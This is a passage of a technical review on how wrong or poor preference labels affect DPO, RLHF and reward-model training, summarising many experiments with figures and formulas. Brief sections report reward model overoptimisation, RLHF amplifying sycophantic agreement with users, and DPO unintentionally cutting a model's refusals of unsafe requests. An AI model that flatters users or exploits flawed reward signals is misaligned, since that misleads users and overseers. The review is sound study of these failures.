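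Im and Li tested the role of separation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behaviour, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. In the model's representation, the two sides were 18.3 units apart for one set ("willingness to make acausal trades") and 5.1 for the other ("desire to remove safety precautions"). Averaged over ten runs, accuracy on the well-separated set remained stable up to a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the other soon began to fall almost linearly. Separation also varied by model. It was larger in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and smaller in a model with 3 billion parameters, and models with greater separation were more robust to flipped labels. The experiments tested only whether a model could tell the preferred answer from the rejected one, which is much easier than writing a good answer.

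Label errors don't cancel out when they share a cause that is visible in the text. Suppose a large set of pairs contains equally good responses, one longer than the other, and the judges pick the longer one 70% of the time. The margin in favour of length settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A hundred times more labels from the same judges would only make that estimate more precise, because averaging removes errors that vary from label to label but leaves the preference for length that these labels share.

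For the same reason, an overall flip rate can be misleading. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong on four-fifths of the pairs, and 60% are wrong on the remaining fifth, where judges needed to check a fact but went by fluency instead. The overall flip rate is only 20%, but if the model can recognise the second group from the text, it will learn a margin of −0.41 there and so prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy right ones. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold at the average flip rate when each pair has its own chance of being flipped, but it may not hold when that chance depends on something the model can detect.

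Pan and colleagues argue that real preference noise is mostly of this uneven kind, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. They also mention AI judges that favour wordy but incorrect answers. Experiments that flip labels at random, such as Im and Li's, therefore test the milder kind of noise.

### How reinforcement learning magnifies a shared error

In RLHF, wrong labels affect the reward model first. Suppose it has learned the bonus of 0.85 points for a longer answer. The language model writes several answers to the egg prompt, and among equally good ones the longest gets the highest score. The reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards that answer, so the next batch is longer on average. The process repeats until the KL penalty outweighs the bonus.

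Under the formula for π*, a bonus of 0.85 multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by exp(0.85/β), which is about 4,800 if β is 0.1. The judges had preferred the longer answer only seven times out of ten. Actual training stops well before the model reaches π*, but it moves the model in that direction, so a slight bias in the labels can become a consistent bias in the model.

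Random errors shrink the gaps between scores in the same formula, as when the gap fell from 1 point to 0.57. Halving every score has the same effect on π* as doubling β, so the main result is a model that stays closer to its starting point and improves less. A shared error instead moves the model toward behavior its developers didn't intend.

DPO's ideal solution contains the same factor of 4,800, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove a bias that comes from the labels. Unlike DPO, RLHF also searches for high-scoring responses. The language model produces text that no labeller saw, and the reward model scores it by extending patterns from its training data. Where a pattern is wrong, some new responses will score well without being good, and training will favour them. This is usually called reward model overoptimisation, which Morimura and colleagues trace to estimation errors in the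 reward model. Pan and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning amplifies errors from noisy labels, but they don't measure the amplification.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who regard the reward model as a safeguard. A reward model that fits its data loosely will not learn many of the isolated flips that DPO might eventually memorise. But a loose fit picks up broad patterns first, so the model will still learn a bias that runs through thousands of pairs.

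### What "unstable" can mean

Researchers and developers often call training on noisy preferences unstable. "Unstable" can refer to at least three measurable things, and the evidence for each is different.

Wrong labels affect the variance of the gradient, meaning how much the push differs from one example to the next. For a comparison that recurs with flip rate ε, the push along the pair's direction is +σ(−m) when the label is right and −σ(m) when it is wrong. These values always differ by 1, so the variance is ε(1 − ε) whatever the margin m. At a flip rate of 20%, the standard deviation is 0.4, compared with an average push of 0.3 at the start of training and zero at the balance point. After the model reaches that point, individual labels still move it at every step, but the movements cancel on average. Averaging over a batch of 64 such examples reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, which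 is one reason noisy runs needn't look erratic.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured something close to this during one pass of DPO over UltraFeedback. They sorted pairs into thirds by distinguishability, which they define as the difference between a judge's scores for the two responses. Their theory predicts noisier gradients when the scores are close. By that definition, the result was the opposite, because the variance of the gradient's size was 1.7 to 2.0 times as high in the "high" third as in the "low" third. But elsewhere the paper ranks pairs so that a higher rank means closer scores, and the result would fit the theory only if "high" has that meaning here too. The measurement therefore doesn't show whether near-ties make gradients noisier. It also doesn't test flipped labels, because they added no wrong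 labels for it. The variance differed more with prompt complexity, by a factor of about 2.7 to 3.2.

Near-ties can make gradients noisier even when a prompt's overall update is small. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt produces only small DPO updates if the model's preferences vary little across pairs of responses to it. This is compatible with large differences between the updates from single examples. If two egg answers are equally good and the labels split evenly, each label pushes the model strongly, but the pushes nearly cancel, so they add noise to training and hardly any direction.

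"Unstable" can also describe the loss curve, but a curve that flattens early and high is what one should expect from noisy data. When comparisons recur, the labels set a floor that the average training loss can't fall below unless the model memorises individual labels. The loss starts at 0.69, and the floor is 0.33 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.50 at 20% and 0.67 at 40%. A training loss well below the floor is more worrying because it indicates memorisation. If the memorisation is doing harm, the loss on pairs kept out of training will rise. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, flips kept the margins down, which is closer to stabilising training than to making it diverge.

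The last meaning is the spread in results between runs that differ only in their random seed. DPO's results can vary a lot between seeds even without added noise. On 50 hard examples that Xu and colleagues tracked, its accuracy ranged from 82% to 98% over three seeds. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, its standard deviation over five seeds was only 0.2 to 0.8 points, depending on the model. The spread depends heavily on the measure, and neither result shows that wrong labels widen it. Showing that would require training several seeds at each flip rate and comparing the spreads as well as the averages.

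## How much performance is lost as wrong labels accumulate?

Random wrong labels reduce performance only slightly when few labels are flipped, but much more as the flip rate nears 50%. In most experiments, preference training still improved the model when researchers flipped 40% of the labels. Errors that follow a pattern can be far more harmful. In one experiment, flipping 10% of the labels according to response length reduced performance more than flipping 40% at random.

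### Flipping labels on purpose

Measuring the loss requires knowing which labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as correct by definition. The starting language model, a T5 with 770 million parameters, generated eight responses to each prompt, which made four pairs.

They labelled the pairs with the gold scores, corrupted some of the labels and trained the small model on the result with DPO. The gold model then judged how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's. They repeated this for summaries of Reddit posts and for Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, at flip rates from 5% to 50%, with five to ten runs per setting. The labels went wrong in one of three ways:

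- **Random noise:** every label had the same chance of being flipped.
- **Stochastic noise:** a simulated judge chose by the Bradley-Terry formula, so most errors fell on pairs with similar scores.
- **Gaussian noise:** each response's score received a random error before the comparison, as if an inaccurate reward model had done the labelling.

At the same flip rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same harm. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time, but at 50% it won less than half the time.

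The factor 1 − 2ε from the previous section helps explain this shape. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes half. With tens of thousands of pairs, a model can still have enough signal to learn from after losing much of it.

Gao and colleagues then tried to limit the damage. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help and sometimes lowered the win rate on summaries. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly made results worse. This is probably because randomly flipped labels weaken the push towards better responses without changing its direction, so restraining the model mostly reduces how much it improves.

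Filtering worked better for some kinds of noise. The filter kept only pairs in which the gold scores gave the better response a high enough probability of winning. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs but raised the win rate at every level of stochastic and Gaussian noise. It did not help with random noise, because random flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance in every case. Developers can't expect quite the same benefit, because this filter used the same gold scores that determined which labels were correct.

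### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues flipped labels in the original human data instead of starting with clean labels. They trained two recent models with DPO and used GPT-5 to compare the trained models with the starting models.

| Model and data | Win rate, no added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
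| Qwen3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered win rate by 5.0 to 8.5 points, and going from 20% to 40% lowered it by another 8.5 to 10.9. The true share of wrong labels is higher than the percentages in the column headings because the data already contained errors. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% at random would bring the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%. The total rises by less than the percentage flipped because some flips correct existing errors.

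The loss looks larger on a different measure. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and makes no comparison with the starting model. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the starting model scored 17.1%, and training on the unaltered labels raised this to 32.1%. With 20% of the labels flipped, the score rose only to 25.1%, so the flips removed nearly half of the gain. SimPO's standard deviation over three runs on unaltered labels was 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

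Reward models can seem more robust than they are, because accuracy measures only whether the better response scores higher. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. They concluded that performance holds until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. At 30%, 13 of their 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, but the worst kept only 79%. With that loss, a model that peaked at 70% accuracy would fall to about 55%, losing most of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. The predicted probabilities also moved towards 50%, even where accuracy held.

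In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that flipping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered reward model accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved at a flip rate of about 16% in a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% in one with 2 billion. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of this selection shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Each reward model's scores for its own picks still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

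In the same kind of test, a reward model trained on wrong labels can even lead to worse responses. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen reward model on HH-RLHF with 40% added label flips, then used it to pick the best of 20 responses. Its picks beat the starting model's default answer only 43.9% of the time.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a smaller loss, with a Llama-3.1-8B reward model staying close to its clean baseline at 25% random label corruption. Because 100% corruption meant entirely random labels in that experiment, some corrupted labels were still correct by chance. With only two possible labels, 25% corruption would mean a flip rate of about 12%.

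### What theory can guarantee

The theorem by Im and Li from the previous section also gives a threshold for how much random noise a model can tolerate. It assumes random flips and two well-separated clusters of prompts, and its other assumptions are restrictive. The clusters are equally large and lie on a high-dimensional sphere, every answer is a single token, and the same token is right for every prompt in a cluster. Training also has to stop while the loss is within a constant factor of its initial value.

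Under these conditions, the share of new pairs that the model misorders very probably stays below a small ceiling as long as

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N)

N is the number of pairs, γ measures how tightly the clusters are packed, and C is a constant. The ceiling doesn't depend on ε, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. More data or tighter clusters move the threshold closer to one half. If C is 1 and N is 60,000, for example, the threshold is a flip rate of 47% for tight clusters (γ = 2) and 27% for loose ones (γ = 1/8). As the flip rate approaches one half, the expected error rises almost linearly to exactly 50%.

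Im and Li found the same shape when they trained a simple linear model on artificial data, averaging over 100 runs per setting. This shape resembles the loss in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which was flat at first and then steep. However, Im and Li expect a larger error if the wrong labels are placed where they do the most harm instead of at random.

### What artificial flips leave out

Real errors cluster on hard pairs, where the two responses are close in quality. Two of the three kinds of noise that Gao and colleagues tested also clustered there and did no extra harm, but they mislabeled even the closest pairs at most half the time. Wu tested a harsher case, flipping every label among the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The smaller reward model reversed 40% of the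 clean model's preferences after the small-margin flips, compared with 23% after the large-margin flips and 20% after the same number of random flips.

This is surprising, because a wrong label produces the largest gradient where the model is confident. It also seems to conflict with *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength hindered a reward model, and that flipping their labels improved it. Both results can be true if most of Wu's hard pairs had right labels and most of the weakest pairs in the other dataset had wrong ones, since a low margin alone doesn't show whether a label is right.

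*RLTHF* (2025) describes the same difficulty in real data, where human errors are mixed with pairs that are hard to judge. Its experiment tries to repair natural errors instead of adding artificial ones, as is usual. The researchers flipped the labels their model disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR) and then ran DPO. The resulting models beat the starting model 55.7% and 60.2% of the time, more often than models trained on the original labels did, so the flips must have corrected more harmful errors than they introduced.

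Real labeling errors can also be systematic, favoring the same kind of response. Cho and colleagues compared flipping labels at random with flipping them based on length, so that the labels favored shorter responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF with DPO and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly.

| Flip rate | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips by length |
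|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

With 10% of the labels flipped by length, the model did little better than chance. The accuracies don't fall steadily, so small differences between rows mean little, but the difference between the columns is large. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the probability of a flip depend on the preference pair.

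In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training amplifies one shared error, a preference for responses that agree with the user. To a first approximation, training makes the model agree with users more if responses that endorse the user's stated belief get a higher average reward than those that don't.

Artificial flips also leave the responses unchanged. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the starting model generated the pairs, so even a wrongly preferred response was one that the model could have generated without the training. In practice, a supervisor who can't judge answers well may not write good ones either.

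### When the demonstrations are unreliable too

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied unreliable demonstrations and unreliable preference labels together. A small language model stood in for a human who finds the task too hard. It wrote the demonstrations for a larger model's SFT, and a second version of it chose between the larger model's responses to supply labels for DPO. The small model's errors were systematic because they came from faulty reasoning. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca). A 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7- or 70-billion-parameter model, or a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one.

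After SFT, the larger models outperformed their supervisors but remained well below what correct demonstrations would have achieved. DPO then improved their performance little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. On GSM8K, DPO did improve the same model with perfect comparisons, so the unreliable comparisons were a large part of the problem.

The best strength of the KL penalty also depended on how reliable the comparisons were. A weak penalty worked best with perfect comparisons because it let the model change a lot. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty led the model to learn the supervisor's mistakes. A strong penalty limited this but also kept the model from unlearning errors it had picked up in SFT. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit from a strong penalty, probably because the errors in their comparisons didn't push the model in a consistent wrong direction.

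Ye and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to repair the SFT data. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), has four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. In the model-supervised experiments, at most 15% of the demonstrations changed per round.
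4. Train a fresh model on the revised data with ordinary SFT.

The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K of a 7-billion-parameter model supervised by a 2-billion one.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

ILR also did better in the other three combinations of task and models. Three alternative losses proposed for noisy preferences ended between 33.9% and 35.3%, close to ordinary DPO. Replacing demonstrations without using the supervisor's comparisons lowered performance, so those comparisons contained useful information despite being unreliable.

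For the DPO results, Ye and colleagues kept only the 15% of comparisons about which the supervisor was most confident. Accuracy after the first round was 36% with this filtering and 32% without it. This supports Gao and colleagues' filtering result under more realistic conditions, since the confidence here came from the unreliable supervisor itself.

They repeated the comparison with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute to compare two answers. One writer described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and a later worker chose the model's correct explanation instead. Over two rounds, ILR improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model more than DPO did. The results resembled those from the simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that people could still judge these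 answers fairly well under time pressure. When both the demonstrations and the comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and ILR was unnecessary, because its advantage comes from repairing poor demonstrations.

### Losses that a win rate can hide

A model can beat its starting point on the tested prompts and still lose other skills. Cho and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on unflipped UltraFeedback labels. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 18.2% after DPO and 18.3% after a variant called α-DPO, but its GSM8K accuracy was 55.5% after DPO and 45.4% after α-DPO. The training method caused this difference, not label noise, but the win rates didn't reflect it. Gao and colleagues measured only win rates, so the model that still beat its starting point at 45% noise may have become worse at something they didn't test.

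## How can a rightly preferred but poor response pull a model down?

A correct label only ranks two responses, but DPO also trains on their text. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, even if the model could already write something better. This can make better answers less likely, though it doesn't always, because DPO can reach a low loss while the preferred response becomes less likely. In most experiments, poor preferred responses reduced the benefit of training but didn't eliminate it. The clearest decline from a starting model is in following exact instructions.

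### Where the probability comes from

Suppose a starting model can give only three answers to the egg prompt.

| Answer | Quality | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Six minutes, then cold water." | Excellent | 0.60 |
| B: "A few minutes, it depends." | Mediocre | 0.30 |
| C: "Fifteen minutes." | Bad | 0.10 |

Every pair in the dataset correctly marks B as better than C. Suppose the model has one adjustable number per answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. DPO then raises B's number and lowers C's by the same amount, leaving A's unchanged. Once B's and C's numbers have each moved by 1, the probabilities are 0.41 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.03 for C. A, the excellent answer, has lost almost a third of its probability, although it appears in none of the pairs.

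Morimura and colleagues argue that poor preferred responses can harm a model in DPO generally. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so making a poor response more likely leaves less probability for good ones. They worry much less about a good response being rejected, because a model has many ways to write a good answer and can lose a few and still answer well.

They also estimate the size of the two effects. Suppose the gradients of the two log-probabilities are about equally large and nearly at right angles, so that a step along one hardly affects the other. A DPO step then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by about as much as it lowers that of the rejected one. But equal changes in log-probability are unequal changes in probability. The preferred response's probability changes δ times as much, where

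δ = π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)

When δ is above 1, the rejected response can't supply all the probability that the preferred one gains, so other responses have to supply the rest. In the egg example, B starts out three times as likely as C, so A loses probability. If B had started out less likely than C, A would have gained probability at first. DPO tends to increase δ during training, which makes the quality of the preferred response more important.

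Morimura and colleagues checked the assumptions about gradients on GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters. They generated 16 continuations of "Let's talk about" and compared all 120 possible pairs. The assumptions roughly held, but the check used only one prompt and an old model, and they acknowledge that the assumptions are strong.

Any exact response of ordinary length has a tiny probability, so making one more likely can't take much probability from others. The effect matters in practice because the probabilities of similar responses rise and fall together. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took one training step on a single pair and tracked how the probabilities of these and other responses changed. The preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while unrelated responses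 hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. If thousands of preferred responses are vague, training could make vague answers more likely in general.

### When both probabilities fall

However, DPO doesn't have to make the preferred response more likely, since its loss can fall while both responses lose probability.

Kim and colleagues prove that many different models can minimise the DPO loss. Starting from any one of them, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a given prompt by the same factor, and distribute the remaining probability among the other responses in any way. The new model also minimises the loss. B could therefore end up much more likely than before, or almost impossible, without changing the loss.

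The preferred response often becomes less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss goes down. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that discuss it.

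Part of the explanation is that developers often fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses before running DPO. *MaPPO* (2025) credits Rafailov and colleagues with an argument that a fall is then inevitable. If the preferred responses look like samples from the starting model, their average change in log-probability is

average of log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] = −KL(π₀ ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can't be positive. The argument doesn't apply if the preferred responses differ from the starting model's own. Poor responses written by a weaker model often do, and their probability can rise.

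Razin and colleagues found that similarity between the two responses is a second cause. They trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" became much more likely. A language model chooses each token by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for every token. A DPO step on this pair moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, and the remaining direction can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

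For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

CHES = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

Here h⁺ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the preferred response, h⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Training on higher-scoring subsets reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs increased it.

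The objection is therefore strongest for pairs of similar responses, where Morimura and colleagues' assumption that the two gradients are nearly at right angles is least plausible.

If a poor preferred response loses probability, the outcome depends on which responses gain it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response concentrates probability on the model's most likely outputs. In the egg example, the most likely output would be A, so displacement could protect a good starting model from a poor preferred response.

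But displacement can also do harm. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal also lowered the refusal rate. They consider displacement often harmless in general instruction training, since DPO usually works well there.

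D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe a case where making the preferred responses more likely may make a model worse. The model's answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, but the dataset prefers responses worth 8 to responses worth 6. They found that about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback came from models ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. That ranking compares models overall, so some of those responses may still be better than what Llama would have written.

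### DPO and RLHF on data of uneven quality

RLHF should be less sensitive to poor text, because the language model learns from its own responses. Morimura and colleagues tested this on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for studying preference training. A 160-million-parameter Pythia model wrote all the responses, and a separate "gold" reward model ranked them, so every label was correct by that model's ranking.

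For the low-quality dataset, the model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the better one became the preferred response. For the high-quality dataset, it wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The best became the preferred response, and one chosen at random from the other 15 became the rejected response. The mixed dataset was half low-quality pairs and half high-quality pairs. The table gives the average gold scores.

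| Dataset | Preferred | Rejected | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | −0.95 | −2.79 | 1.84 |
| Mixed | −1.55 | −2.98 | 1.43 |
| Low quality | −2.15 | −3.18 | 1.03 |

Over five runs, DPO produced a worse model when trained on the mixed data than on the high-quality data. RLHF, using PPO and a 70-million-parameter reward model, did about equally well on both. RLHF was therefore less sensitive to the choice of data, but its overall results were comparable to DPO's.

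This result supports the probability argument, but the high-quality data also had a wider quality gap, which could have helped DPO by itself. DPO did worse on the low-quality data than on the better data, but this doesn't show that poor responses pushed a model below its starting point. The low-quality data was also only mildly poor, since it consisted of the better of two responses by the same model. Morimura and colleagues compared DPO with RLHF only on the 160-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards.

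### Removing pairs the model can already beat

Morimura and colleagues propose filtered DPO (fDPO) as a remedy. Before each pass through the data, fDPO discards every pair whose preferred response scores below the current model's own answer, according to a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. It then runs one pass of DPO on the remaining pairs.

As the language model improves, fewer preferred responses are better than its own answers, so fDPO may discard a response by the fourth pass that was useful in the first. The number of remaining pairs shrinks roughly exponentially. In one set of runs, fDPO made twice as many passes as DPO but took slightly less time, 2.5 days instead of 2.8.

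On the mixed dataset, fDPO performed about as well as ordinary DPO did on the high-quality dataset, with both the 160-million-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter models. On the low-quality dataset alone, it improved the smaller model's result by 4.1%, with a standard error of 1.9.

Another experiment used Anthropic's dialogues and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A quarter of the data kept the original responses, which Morimura and colleagues treated as high quality, and the fine-tuned starting model wrote the responses for the rest. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's.

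| Data | DPO win rate | fDPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

Two people also compared the outputs of DPO and fDPO on 50 helpfulness prompts and 50 harmlessness prompts, without knowing which method produced which output. They preferred fDPO's output in 66% of the helpfulness judgments and 60% of the harmlessness judgments.

These gains don't prove that poor text was the only problem. The filter tends to keep pairs whose preferred response scores high, and such pairs may also have wider quality gaps. If the reward model overrates a poor preferred response, the pair can remain after every filtering pass, and such pairs make up a growing share of the remaining data. Discarding a pair only when the model's own answer beat the preferred response by a margin made the filter more precise, but the trained models generally got worse.

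### A formula for where DPO ends up

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss completely. (They are not the Pan and colleagues who estimated noise with Cleanlab.) For a prompt x, let π_w(y | x) be the share of preferred responses that are y, and π_l(y | x) the share of rejected responses that are y. The final model is then

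π(y | x) ∝ [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β) · π₀(y | x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on how much more often the response appears as preferred than as rejected.

The theorem assumes that, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws. The data then mark y as better than another response y′ with frequency π_w(y) π_l(y′), and the reverse with frequency π_w(y′) π_l(y). When a comparison recurs, the implicit margin settles at the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies:

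log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)] − log[π_w(y′)/π_l(y′)]

The margin also equals β times the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. So each response's log-probability must change by (1/β) log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)] plus a constant shared by all responses, which gives the formula.

Here is the egg example again, with β set to 1 and a dataset in which most preferred responses are B and most rejected ones are C.

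| Answer | Start | Share of preferred | Share of rejected | Ratio | Start × ratio | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (excellent) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B (mediocre) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 5.40 | 0.90 |
| C (bad) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1/18 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

The model correctly learns that B is better than C, but it also produces its best answer, A, much less often. A appears equally often as preferred and as rejected, so its ratio is 1. Its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.10 only because B's ratio is much larger.

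The independence assumption matters a lot here because it implies that 4.5% of the pairs mark B as better than A and only 0.25% mark A as better than B. When these two best answers are compared, the label is wrong 18 times out of 19. If judges had compared A and B fairly, and often enough to fit the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's ideal solution would raise A's probability above its starting value, however many pairs contained B. If A had never appeared in the data, the loss would not determine A's probability, as Kim and colleagues' result shows.

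A poor preferred response can thus do harm in two ways. The data may lack comparisons between it and better answers, so the loss does nothing to stop the model from making those answers less likely. Or the data may include such comparisons but wrongly mark the poor response as the better one. These errors are likely when developers take all the preferred responses from one source and all the rejected ones from another, without comparing them. The independence assumption is then realistic, and some of the "preferred" responses will be worse than the rejected ones they are paired with.

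In practice β is often about 0.1, which raises the ratios to the tenth power. The formula would then give A a probability of about one in two trillion. Real training stops long before that, so the formula shows the direction of change better than its size.

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, π_l and π₀ cancel and the final model is π_w, which imitates the preferred responses exactly. Pan, Cai and colleagues prove a similar result for small β when the preferred responses stay fixed and the current model generates new rejected responses throughout training. The weight σ(−m) is then close to one half for every pair. The average of ∇ log π over a model's own samples is zero because its probabilities add up to one. The push away from the rejected responses therefore nearly cancels, leaving something close to SFT on the preferred responses, plus a penalty for moving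 away from the starting model.

They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not preference training. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, this kind of DPO scored 19.0% with one dataset and 37.6% with another. Plain SFT on the same preferred responses scored 18.7% and 35.8%. When DPO works almost like imitation, we shouldn't expect the model's responses to be much better than the preferred responses it was trained on.

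### Varying one side of the pair at a time

Pan, Cai and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT with preference data of controlled quality. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. For each prompt they gathered five responses and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then either fixed the preferred response as the best and varied the rejected one, or fixed the rejected response as the worst and varied the preferred one. Each figure is an average of three runs.

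| Preferred / rejected | AlpacaEval 2, Open Assistant 2 | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback | IFEval, Open Assistant 2 | IFEval, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 12.7 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 | 72.1 | 76.0 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 | 72.3 | 77.4 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
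| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

When the preferred response was always the best one, varying the quality of the rejected response changed AlpacaEval 2 scores by less than 2 points for models trained on Open Assistant 2 and by about 3 for those trained on UltraFeedback. When the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the preferred response from low quality to the best added 5.7 points with Open Assistant 2 and 10.7 with UltraFeedback.

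The second design also changes the quality gap. On Open Assistant 2, the average gap in reward-model score was about 1.0 for low-against-worst pairs and 5.0 for best-against-worst pairs. But comparing the two designs suggests that the gap wasn't the main cause. On UltraFeedback, the average gap was 2.3 for best-against-high pairs and 3.6 for low-against-worst pairs, yet the best-against-high pairs gave a result almost 8 points higher.

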